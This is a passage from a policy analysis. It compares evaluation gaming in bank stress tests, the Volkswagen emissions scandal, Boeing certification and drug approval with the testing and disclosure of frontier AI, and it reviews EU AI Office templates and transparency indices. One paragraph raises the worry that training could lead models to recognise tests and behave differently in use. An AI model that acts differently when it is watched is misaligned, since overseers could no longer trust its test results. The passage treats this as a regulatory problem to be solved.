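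Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, thinks the fear of gaming is overstated. American Banker's *Bowman critiques stress tests for volatility, duplicity and opacity* reports her view that disclosure helps banks make better decisions, and that the Fed can change the test if it finds gaming. That fix works only if the Fed can change the test quickly. Barr (2026) complained in February, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, that the Fed was already proposing to freeze banks' capital buffers at outdated levels, and he blamed the comment process.

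Barr's warnings are mostly predictions, and the new rules are too recent to test them. But the argument about one-sided comments applies well to AI, because five developers would have strong reasons to challenge a threshold that was too strict and little reason to challenge one that was too lax. Outsiders do find errors in tests, as OpenAI did in SEC-bench Pro, so complete secrecy would be a mistake too. An AI regulator could publish each set of questions after using it and consider comments when writing the next set. That would let anyone criticize the method without letting developers see the current questions in advance. The regulator would have to show old questions about biological weapons only to cleared experts.

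Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the test leaves out the danger. Carpenter and Ezell point out that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

### Cars that passed in the laboratory

In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests. In the official test, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed, published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and it ran the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

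Outsiders found the problem by changing the test conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust from diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. In their 2014 report, one Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the US limit and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

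Carmakers could also benefit from a predictable test without breaking the law. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* reports compared official carbon dioxide figures for new European cars with drivers' fuel use. The gap grew from about 8% in 2001 to about 39% in 2017. Much of this was legal. The European test was short and gentle, and the rules let manufacturers choose favorable tires, temperatures and car preparation, which they did more fully over time. A manufacturer could also choose which country's authority approved its cars, and it paid the laboratory that tested them.

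From September 2017, the European Union required new types of car to pass an on-road test for nitrogen oxides in addition to the laboratory test. The car carries portable measuring equipment in real traffic, and the route, weather and driving vary within set limits, so it is much harder for software to recognize the test. Although the first version allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit, roadside measurements by the TRUE Initiative, an ICCT partnership, later found much lower emissions from diesel cars approved under the new rules.

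The EU replaced its old laboratory test for carbon dioxide with a more realistic one and made manufacturers fit new cars with devices that record fuel use. In its first report on that data in 2024, the European Commission found that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more than their official figures, and plug-in hybrids about 3.5 times as much. The official test had assumed that people would drive hybrids on electric power far more than they do, an error that even honest laboratory work would not have revealed.

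AI models can sometimes recognize a test too. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that did this, but Carpenter and Ezell mention a worry that training could encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. This could happen even if nobody at the company intended it. A developer could then report its test results honestly and still be wrong about how its model behaves in use.

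The remedy carries over only in part, because help with a weapon is harder to measure than exhaust. A regulator could approximate a road test by buying ordinary customer accounts and attacking a model's safeguards without telling the developer which accounts it was using. The European Commission's power to have logging switched off during an evaluation serves a similar purpose. But such testing wouldn't reveal much about an unreleased model or a released model's hidden abilities. Regulators can also recall a car after finding a problem because it stays on the road for years, whereas a developer may have replaced a model by the time anyone understands how it behaved.

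Researchers could tell that Volkswagen's cars were far too dirty because a government had set an emissions limit, so the scandal isn't a good argument for letting manufacturers write their own tests. The test was weak because Volkswagen knew exactly when and how the EPA would measure its cars.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it wrong readings. Boeing had added MCAS to make the new aircraft handle like older 737s.

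The FAA sets the safety standards for aircraft, but it lets some Boeing employees decide on its behalf whether a design meets them, so the FAA doesn't need to hire specialists in every part of an aircraft. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016.

An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had made the system much more powerful during development without fully updating the documents the FAA relied on. The panel also found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA.

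A US House committee found in its final report in September 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to a fault in MCAS within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the outcome as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

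Not every inquiry blamed delegation. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the government should improve it, not abandon it. Congress also kept delegation in December 2020, but the FAA must now approve the individuals who do this work. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical features.

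The standards were also a problem. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules, and the House committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. So an honest employee checking only for compliance might have approved the design. An auditor in Illinois who checks a developer's conduct against the developer's own framework could make the same mistake.

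Aviation, like frontier AI, has very few firms. The FAA couldn't easily turn to a competitor for expertise on Boeing's designs, and it knew that delay would hurt one of the country's biggest exporters. The US government would face similar pressure with OpenAI or Anthropic. But a crash is unmistakable and flight recorders help investigators work out the cause, whereas a model may give an attacker useful advice without leaving any sign that it did.

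Outside evaluators at AI companies are in a better position than Boeing's delegates because the developer doesn't employ them. A licensed assessor (IVO) would also have a legal right to see records, but that right is of little use if the assessor doesn't know that something important has changed. Boeing took years to develop the 737 MAX, and the right people still didn't learn of a change to MCAS. An AI developer can change a model's training, tools or safeguards in a day. The law should require developers to tell assessors about any change that could affect a completed test, and should treat the old result as invalid until the assessor has reviewed it.

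### What drug approval needs and frontier AI lacks

Drug approval combines company testing with a government veto. A company tests a new drug on animals and then in human trials, which the regulator observes and uses to decide whether the company may sell it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the regulator's powers over testing and approval strengthen each other. Companies follow the regulator's testing rules because they need its approval, and they do more testing than they otherwise would. They also have a reason to behave well, since their future profits depend on getting the next drug approved.

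This appears to solve much of the problem of who should choose the test, and politicians and researchers have proposed an FDA for AI. But Carpenter and Ezell think drug approval relies on several conditions that frontier AI meets only partly or not at all:

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule, which stays the same | Extra training or new software tools can change a model's risks |
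| Known companies | Sponsors register their drugs and trials | The main developers are known, but cheaper training could add many smaller ones |
| Measurable risks | Doctors know the common harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur | Some harms have never happened, and nobody can assign them a reliable probability |
| Visible testing | Regulators and hospitals know that a trial is taking place | Developers have reasons to share little, and their documentation is inconsistent |
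| Visible development | Selling an unapproved drug in secret is difficult | A company might not announce a new model, though its use of computing power could reveal it |

They don't claim that an approval system is impossible, and they expect better tests and experience with other rules to help. Some of the conditions look easier to meet than in 2024. Only about five companies are at the frontier, the European Commission can demand access to their models, and outside evaluators have started working inside two of the companies. There has been much less progress on the first and third conditions. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which resembled a drug trial, left the models' effect very uncertain.

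Timing is another difference. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal an unreleased AI model. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. A regulator would therefore need a say before the riskiest tests, or perhaps before a large training run.

Regulators also struggle to get companies to finish their research after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI developer that released a model after promising a long biology trial might never finish the trial, especially once it had a newer model to sell. Approval that expired on a fixed date would give the developer a stronger reason to finish.

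The drug industry's practice of registering trials in advance would be easier to copy than its whole approval system. Before testing a model, a developer would tell the regulator what it planned to measure, how many attempts it would allow, how it would count refusals and what result would make it act. The developer could still choose the method, but it couldn't change the scoring after seeing the results without the regulator noticing. The regulator could also run a few tests the developer hadn't seen. If the model did much worse on safety in those tests than in the developer's, or turned out to be far more capable, the regulator would have good reason to delay the release until the developer explained the difference.

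## How an AI Office builds a disclosure template

Registering tests in advance helps a regulator only if every developer registers the same details, which requires a standard form. The AI Act requires the AI Office to write a form for general-purpose models, though it covers training data rather than safety tests. To write it, the AI Office had to settle a dispute much like the one a risk template would start. Outsiders wanted more detail than developers wanted to disclose, and the law was vague about how much was enough.

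### From one clause to a six-page form

Article 53(1)(d) requires every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using the AI Office's template. Unlike the systemic-risk duties, this one also applies to less capable models. Recital 107 explains that the summary should be comprehensive but not technically detailed. It should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it should take account of trade secrets. These aims conflict, because a novelist thinking of suing wants to know whether a particular book was in the data, but a developer doesn't want rivals to see a full list of books.

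The AI Office consulted the public from July 30 to September 18, 2024, and received more than 430 responses. On January 17, 2025, it presented an outline of the template to the group working on the copyright part of the Code of Practice. Its slides, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), report that industry opposed naming individual works or web addresses, or giving the exact proportions of the training data mix. Rightsholders and nonprofits wanted developers to list every work. The AI Office proposed to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

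Members of the group had two weeks to reply, in at most 500 words. The AI Office took account of comments from 111 stakeholders and discussed the draft with member states and the European Parliament. The Commission published the final text on July 24, 2025, a few weeks later than planned and nine days before developers had to start using it. The process took almost a year. Developers must use this template even if they refuse to sign the code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

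### What developers have to disclose about training data

The final form, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), has three sections. They cover general information about the model and its data, the sources of the data, and the steps the developer took to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. The structure barely changed after January, but many of the fields did:

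| Information | Outline, January 2025 | Final template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | A figure for each type (text, images, audio, video), plus a size for each source | One of three ranges for each type, with all sources added together |
| Kinds of content | Boxes to tick, such as fiction or news | Free text |
| Public datasets | Name those above 5% of the category | Name those above 3% of the public data of the same type |
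| Data licensed from rightsholders | Total size for each type | Yes or no, and the types |
| Other private datasets | Name those above 5% of the category | Name the main ones only if they are publicly known, and describe the rest |
| Websites the developer scraped | Top 10% of domain names for each type | Top 10% of domain names by amount of content, across all types |
| Data from users | Size, and a list of the services that collected it | Yes or no, and a description of the services |

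Most of these changes reduced what developers have to disclose. The change to the threshold for public datasets increased it, but those datasets are the least secret. The Commission says it set a different level of detail for each source to protect trade secrets. For example, it asks for very little about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about it.

The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the top is 10,000 times the bottom. With ranges this wide, readers can't work out a developer's recipe, but they also can't learn much about how two models differ.

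The list of domain names is more informative. Suppose a developer scraped two million websites. On the natural reading, it has to list the 200,000 that supplied the most content. A small publisher ranked 600,000th won't appear, and a large one will see its domain name but not which articles the developer took. The Commission recommends that developers answer rightsholders who ask about a site that isn't on the list, but doesn't require it.

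A small or medium-sized company needs to list only its top 1,000 domains, or the top 5% if that is fewer. The January outline had denied this option to small companies whose models pose systemic risk, but the final text allows it. A start-up that trained a frontier model on the same two million websites could therefore leave out 99.95% of them.

The list also covers only sites that the developer scraped or paid someone to scrape. A developer that downloads a public archive, such as a Common Crawl snapshot, reports it as a public dataset and gives a link. Two developers could therefore train on the same web pages and file very different summaries, but this is a limited problem because anyone can inspect a public archive.

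Developers must publish the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market. If they train the model further on new data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether a particular book or article was in the training data.

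According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time! EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, some developers still feared for their trade secrets, and many rightsholders thought the summaries wouldn't help them enforce their rights. Some of this dissatisfaction was unavoidable because the form has a single, public version, so any detail that would help a novelist or a regulator would also reach the developer's competitors.

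### One fact at several levels of detail

The Code of Practice avoids this problem by having developers give different readers different information. Its transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which developers fill in for three audiences: companies that build products on the model, national authorities, and the AI Office. Developers give the companies their parts without waiting for a request. National authorities and the AI Office must request theirs, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for the items they strictly need.

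Take an invented model with 412 billion parameters (weights), trained on 15.4 trillion tokens of text with 3.2 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Between them, the public summary and the form would give each reader the following:

| Fact | Public | Companies building on the model | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | 2 × 10¹³ tokens | 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens |
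| Size of the model | Nothing | 100–500 billion parameters | 100–500 billion parameters | 4.1 × 10¹¹ parameters |
| Computing power for training | Nothing | Nothing | 10²⁵ operations | 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations |

The figures for parameters and computing power are easy to compare across developers because the form fixes their units and precision. For training data, developers choose and define the unit themselves, so one might count tokens and another documents. Other fields are boxes to tick, such as those showing whether the training data came from web crawling, users or other AI models. The rest are free text, with recommended lengths from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on the training process. Developers also have to explain how they measured computing power and energy, since two companies could otherwise count different things under the same heading.

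The form has no field for safety test results, which go into the model report instead. The code's safety and security chapter requires that report from signatories whose models pose systemic risk.

### A model report is a list of contents

The chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), specifies what a model report must contain but does not provide a form to fill in. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable, and how it decided to go ahead. It must also describe its safeguards and their limits, attach any available reports by outside evaluators, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

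For each relevant evaluation, the developer must give the results, describe the tasks, and explain how it ran the test, scored it, and drew out the model's abilities. It must also compare the model's results with human results where those exist. It must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples are a good idea because an official reading them might spot a problem with the test, such as missing files, that wouldn't be clear from the score alone.

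All of this is free text, and the list doesn't include the number of attempts or the uncertainty in a score. An official could argue that both belong under how the developer ran the test. But one developer could put them in a table, another in a footnote, and a third could write only that it "ran the evaluation repeatedly". The full report goes to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

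The Act doesn't require the AI Office to write a template for these reports, but the Office can offer one, as it has for incidents. On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a way for developers to show they comply with the Act. The template's fields follow nine items in the code, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response.

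The code requires the first seven of these items in an initial report, due within 2 to 15 days depending on the kind of harm. Developers then file an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The root cause and any related pattern of near misses can wait for the later reports. This is sensible, because a developer may not know the root cause of a break-in five days after hearing about it and would have to guess if the form required one.

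act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests that the template has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an official could count three reports about the same break-in as three incidents. A separate form for high-risk AI systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has boxes for this.

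The AI Office has since published at least one more template, for complaints by companies that build on a general-purpose model, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. It had apparently not published a template for model reports by early December 2026. When it met signatories on July 17, they discussed web crawlers, releases in response to unsafe competitors, and monitoring how people use models. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* mentions no work on a template for model reports.

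### Choosing the fields

In its markup of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology lists what a disclosure duty needs to work. Someone has to define the fields and the level of detail, set a schedule, and choose where developers file. A regulator should get a confidential, unredacted version to check whether the public one is complete, and someone has to settle disputes over redactions. The EU's code already covers the schedule and the unredacted copy fairly well, but it is weakest on the fields and on disputes.

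A regulator choosing the template's fields could start from existing reporting criteria. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits. They wrote the criteria for voluntary use in published model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) has since applied them to three developers' reports.

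Three of the criteria concern the threat, including which result would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability. Nine cover how the testers built and graded the test. Three cover elicitation, three cover the model's performance, and five cover what the developer compares the model with. The last five concern the conclusion, including how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

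No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. In a cyber test with hidden flags, for example, the computer checks the answer, so the six criteria on human and AI graders don't apply. If the developer has results from human experts, the two criteria for tests without a human baseline don't apply either, which leaves 20. McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward, and they expect a few sentences to be enough for many of the criteria.

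McCaslin and colleagues also tried to stop developers from complying without telling readers anything. Developers can easily give a vague answer to a broad question like how they built the test, so the standard covers specifics, such as the question-writers' expertise and whether anyone checked the answer key independently. Each criterion has a minimum requirement for half a point and a fuller one for a full point. Five people used a late draft to score two model reports, and McCaslin and colleagues clarified the wording in response to their feedback.

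STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a terrible test, and the standard can't show that a model is safe. That limit is reasonable for a disclosure template too, because a regulator needs to know what a test was before it can object to it.

### One entry, filled in

The following entry is for an invented developer, Northlake, and its model Heron 3. The test is invented as well.

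| Field | Northlake's entry | What a reader can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 3, January 12, 2027, with refusals removed. Customers get the same model with refusals and monitoring. | Whether each developer tested the model it sells, an earlier version or a less restricted one |
| Risk and attacker | Cyber offence by a five-person criminal group with some hacking experience and $5,000 per target | How capable an attacker each developer assumed |
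| Test | PatchGap, version 2, all 120 tasks. Each uses a software flaw published after the model's training data ends. | Whether two scores come from the same test |
| Elicitation | Command line and debugger, no internet, up to 30 million tokens per attempt. Staff adjusted the prompts on 40 other tasks. Scores stopped rising at 20 million tokens. | How hard each developer tried |
| Attempts | Ten per task, 1,200 in all | Whether a better score only reflects more tries |
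| Score | 45% of attempts succeeded (95% interval: 37–53%). The model solved 60% of tasks at least once (51–69%). | Which model did better, and whether the difference could be chance |
| Baselines | Heron 2 scored 28% with the same settings. Professional hackers solved 52% of the tasks within 16 hours each. | How far the model has moved from its predecessor and how close it is to experts |
| Threshold | 50% of attempts, set on November 3, 2026. A model that reaches it needs identity checks for customers who use its hacking features. | Who sets a high bar, and who moved it after seeing the score |
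| Decision | Treated as reached, because the interval includes 50%. Released on February 2, 2027, with identity checks, nine working days after the last result. | What each developer does about a similar result |
| Disagreement | An outside evaluator wanted to apply the threshold to the score over ten attempts. | Whether the verdict depended on a contested choice |
| Redactions | Prompts (120 words, security) and tool settings (300 words, trade secret). The regulator has both. | How much each developer withholds, and on what grounds |

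Suppose a competitor announces that its model scored 52% on PatchGap and is below its cyber threshold. A customer might conclude that this model is better at hacking than Heron 3 but less dangerous. The competitor's form might show that it used version 1 of the test, counted a task as solved if any of four attempts worked, and set its threshold at 70%. In that case, the customer can't tell from the two scores which model is better at hacking, and the competitor's model is below its threshold largely because that threshold is higher.

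The template should specify how to calculate the uncertainty interval, because otherwise the developer could pick whichever calculation it preferred. Northlake could have treated its 1,200 attempts as 1,200 independent tests, which gives an interval of 42–48%, safely below the threshold. But these were ten attempts at each of 120 tasks, so they were not independent. In this example, the model never solved 48 of the tasks and solved the other 72 about three times out of four, so the score depends heavily on which tasks the test included. An interval that accounts for this runs from about 37% to 53%, which means the model could be above the threshold.

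The date beside the threshold may be the most useful detail in the table. STREAM gives full credit only if the report states whether the developer set its threshold before or after running the test. If Northlake registered the figure in advance, the regulator could check the date. The table includes a row on attempts because a percentage alone doesn't fully specify a threshold, as the calculation with ten attempts showed.

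Version numbers, attempts, token limits, scores and dates should be fixed fields, with units. Developers need free text to describe the attacker and explain the decision, though a word limit would help. A menu might work for common judgment calls, such as how to count refusals, and Martino Lena's taxonomy could supply the options. The menu would need an "other" box with room to explain, or developers would put new methods in old categories that don't fit.

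Some tests won't fit this form. A token limit means little in a laboratory trial with novices, which instead needs fields for who took part, how the researchers assigned them to groups, and how many dropped out. McCaslin and colleagues warn that their criteria aren't sufficient for such trials or for attempts to break safeguards. A regulator would be better off with a short common section for every test and a separate page for each type.

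### When a developer has to file again

Northlake's entry describes the model on one day. Under the code, developers must update a model report when something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, or a better method of evaluation. If a developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. It must also file an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update includes a log of what changed and why.

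These triggers are well chosen, but the developer decides whether a change is material. A template could add a mechanical check. After each change to training or tools, Northlake would rerun the 120 tasks and file a new entry if the score fell outside the old interval of 37–53%. The score on the same tasks would rarely move that far by chance alone. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, one attempt at each task would cost at most $36,000.

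A developer normally has to give the AI Office the full report by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the report can come up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the developer's reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the wider risks, but it doesn't need the detailed evaluation results. For up to three weeks after a model goes on sale, officials could therefore have the developer's justification without most of the evidence behind it. An entry like Northlake's fits on a page, and the developer needs all of it to decide whether to release the model. A template could require these entries on the day of release and let the longer descriptions follow.

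The code lets developers file through a public link or a secure channel that the AI Office chooses. Developers publish training summaries on their own websites. For test results, a single public register run by the regulator would be better, because readers could still find old versions after a company redesigned its site. The Commission issued its incident template as PDF and Word files, according to MLex (2025), so anyone analyzing a hundred completed reports has to extract the answers first. The Commission aims to offer the training template as an online form, which would avoid that step.

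Without a common form, American developers would have to report similar facts on several forms, since California, New York, Illinois and the EU each have their own recipient for the reports. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a single standard for reports on models that companies use internally, meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU at once. If regulators agreed on the common part of a form, each could still add a page of its own.

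### Who decides what stays secret

OpenAI's blueprint would let companies redact their reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. The Institute for Security and Technology calls these categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The code similarly lets developers remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The AI Office can compare that summary with the full report, but the chapter gives researchers no way to challenge redactions they consider excessive.

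The full report may also be incomplete, because developers can leave out whatever national security law requires them to. If the US government classified the results of its own tests on a model, an American developer might have to withhold them from the AI Office, even if they were the best evidence available.

STREAM lets a developer omit hazardous details, such as the name of a pathogen in a sample question, if it shows them to an independent body such as an AI security institute and includes that body's statement in the report. The statement tells readers that someone outside the company has seen the details, but it doesn't establish that the developer was right to withhold them from everyone else.

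The training template avoids most of these disputes because the Commission decided in advance, field by field, what developers could keep confidential. Rightsholders dislike some of those decisions, but companies can't remake them in each filing. A risk template could do the same. The model version, number of attempts, score, threshold, dates and decision would always be public, since none of them would help an attacker much or let a rival copy the model. Prompts, tool settings and dangerous task content would be confidential by default, but the regulator would receive them in full.

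That would leave fewer hard cases. Northlake might argue that its token limit reveals how efficient its model is, or a researcher might argue that 300 words of tool settings can't all be a trade secret. The form should give each redaction a number, a length and a reason from a short list, so that an outsider can challenge one without seeing the text. An official who has the full version could then decide within, say, 20 working days and publish their reasons. If the developer appealed, the text would have to stay secret until the appeal ended, because nobody can undo a publication.

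## Whether templates make developers' disclosures comparable

Two developers could fill in a form like Northlake's completely and honestly, and a reader might still not know whose model is more dangerous. Readers may want to compare coverage (whether both developers tested for a risk such as help with biological weapons), method (such as how many attempts each model had) and results (which model did worse).

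A template can make disclosures comparable in coverage and method by requiring developers to report on the same topics and describe their tests in the same terms. Comparable results also require a common test. OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers on one biology test, while SecureBio leaves refusals out. If a template required both groups to state how they treat refusals, readers would know not to compare their scores directly. If it also required the number of refusals, readers could convert one score into the other. But no template field would make the scores comparable if the two groups had asked the model different questions.

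### Disclosure without a required form

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked what developers disclose since 2023. University researchers give each company up to 100 points for making specific facts public, such as how much computing power it used in training or whether outsiders evaluated its model's risks. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe all three editions:

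| Edition | Companies scored | Indicators | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original set | Researchers' search of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original set | Reports the companies prepared | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised set | Company reports for seven, researchers' search for six | 40.7 | 95 |

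Wan and colleagues say that much of the improvement in 2024 came from a change in how the researchers collected the information. The improvement and the decline in 2025 therefore don't simply show that companies became more open and then less so. Once companies had to prepare a report for the index, they published new facts on 16.6 indicators on average, so even a voluntary form got them to disclose more.

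The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers revised the indicators, scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and had to look up the answers for six companies that didn't prepare a report. Mistral, one of those six, fell by 37 points, but Meta prepared a report and still fell by 29. At least some of the decline was real, because AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

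Comparisons within one edition are more reliable, since every company is scored on the same indicators. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The index mostly measures coverage. Companies tend to disclose that they evaluated their models for risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a hacking challenge or remembered the solution. STREAM's voluntary criteria cover many of the missing details about method.

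### The EU's compulsory summary

A regulator does require a form for the training-data summary, but few developers published one at first. In December 2025, four months after the duty took effect, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data in model cards. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January and found four, all from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft file that looked like one but didn't have the official title. In March, leading developers still had none, as Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

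The Commission gained the power to fine companies on August 2. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries. The Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, also keeps a running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which has since reached 80 summaries from 28 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some of the growth comes from new models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines did more than the template to get the large companies to file summaries.

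The Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna. The Lab calls this list preliminary. A developer may not need a separate summary for a model that differs little from its base model, and some summaries may exist but be hard to find. Four of the 46 are IBM models and two are from Writer, even though both companies were among the three highest scorers in the 2025 index.

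Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into 242 checks to judge how well developers fill it in. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, and important fields count for more. The checks produce a transparency grade, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. A usefulness grade covers whether people can find and understand the information.

Of the 64 summaries the Lab has graded, 15 got an A or B for transparency, 46 got a C+ or C, and three got a D+ or D. Small developers did best. Pleias, a French company, has two summaries in the A range, and so does OpenLLM France. None of the summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI did better than C+, and most of them got D+ for usefulness.

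These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, which isn't quite the same as how much it revealed. Bria AI got a B+ for a model trained only on licensed data, which the template requires developers to say very little about. The researchers also chose the grading weights themselves and counted optional fields as compulsory, so a C doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

Most developers say they used Common Crawl but don't name the version, so outsiders can't tell which snapshot of the archive to inspect. Google covered whole families of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for related models, which often revealed important differences between them. Some developers, including Mistral, didn't name their web crawlers, so website owners can't tell which ones to block.

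The list of scraped websites should have been the most useful part of the template, but developers lacked clear instructions for compiling it. Two weeks after the Commission published the template, *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether developers should identify the top 10% of domain names across all content or separately for each type, and how they should measure the content's size. The Commission was preparing further guidance.

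Two developers with identical data could publish lists that have no names in common, depending on how they rank the sites, and each could say it had followed the template. Suppose a developer scraped text from 900 news sites and video from 100 video sites. If it ranks them all together by file size, the video sites will probably fill the list, because video files are so large. If it ranks each type separately, it will name 90 news sites and ten video sites. If it ranks them all together by number of pages, the list might contain only news sites.

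The AI Accountability Lab reported in August that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. A precise definition would be easy to add, but it would help only if the AI Office also rejected summaries without a list.

### The OECD's questionnaire

The EU template combines fixed fields with free text. The first version of the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, relied almost entirely on open questions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, launched the framework in February 2025. Participation is voluntary, and companies that took part answered 39 questions on subjects such as risk evaluation, security and incident management, with no page limit.

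*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 submissions made by late November 2025, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on its models. About a third linked heavily to other documents, and some companies gave links instead of answering. A linked page can change after the company files its report, so a reader in 2027 may not see what the company relied on in 2025.

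The answers were weakest on method and results. Companies described safety evaluations and red teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most didn't clearly separate current practices from planned ones. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which amounted to "Does your organization do X?" A company could answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining what the policy did. Large, well-staffed developers sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones and referred readers to documents they had already published.

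The open format was meant to accommodate a varied group of respondents, including telecom operators, consultancies and firms with fewer than ten employees. A form designed for frontier developers would have suited few of them. A voluntary scheme also has to avoid driving participants away. Bogen and colleagues cite interviews by University of Tokyo researchers in which participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. A regulator supervising about five frontier developers doesn't have these problems, because the companies are similar and can't opt out.

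The OECD has since revised the framework after feedback and a pilot, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. An official quoted by IT-Online said the streamlined process would particularly help small and medium-sized companies. A simpler process should bring in more reports, but it won't necessarily make the answers more comparable. Bogen and colleagues had recommended mixing structured questions with open ones and adding quantitative measures. The OECD's next review will include reports received by September 1, 2026, and should show whether the answers have improved.

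### The same 25 scenarios for every model

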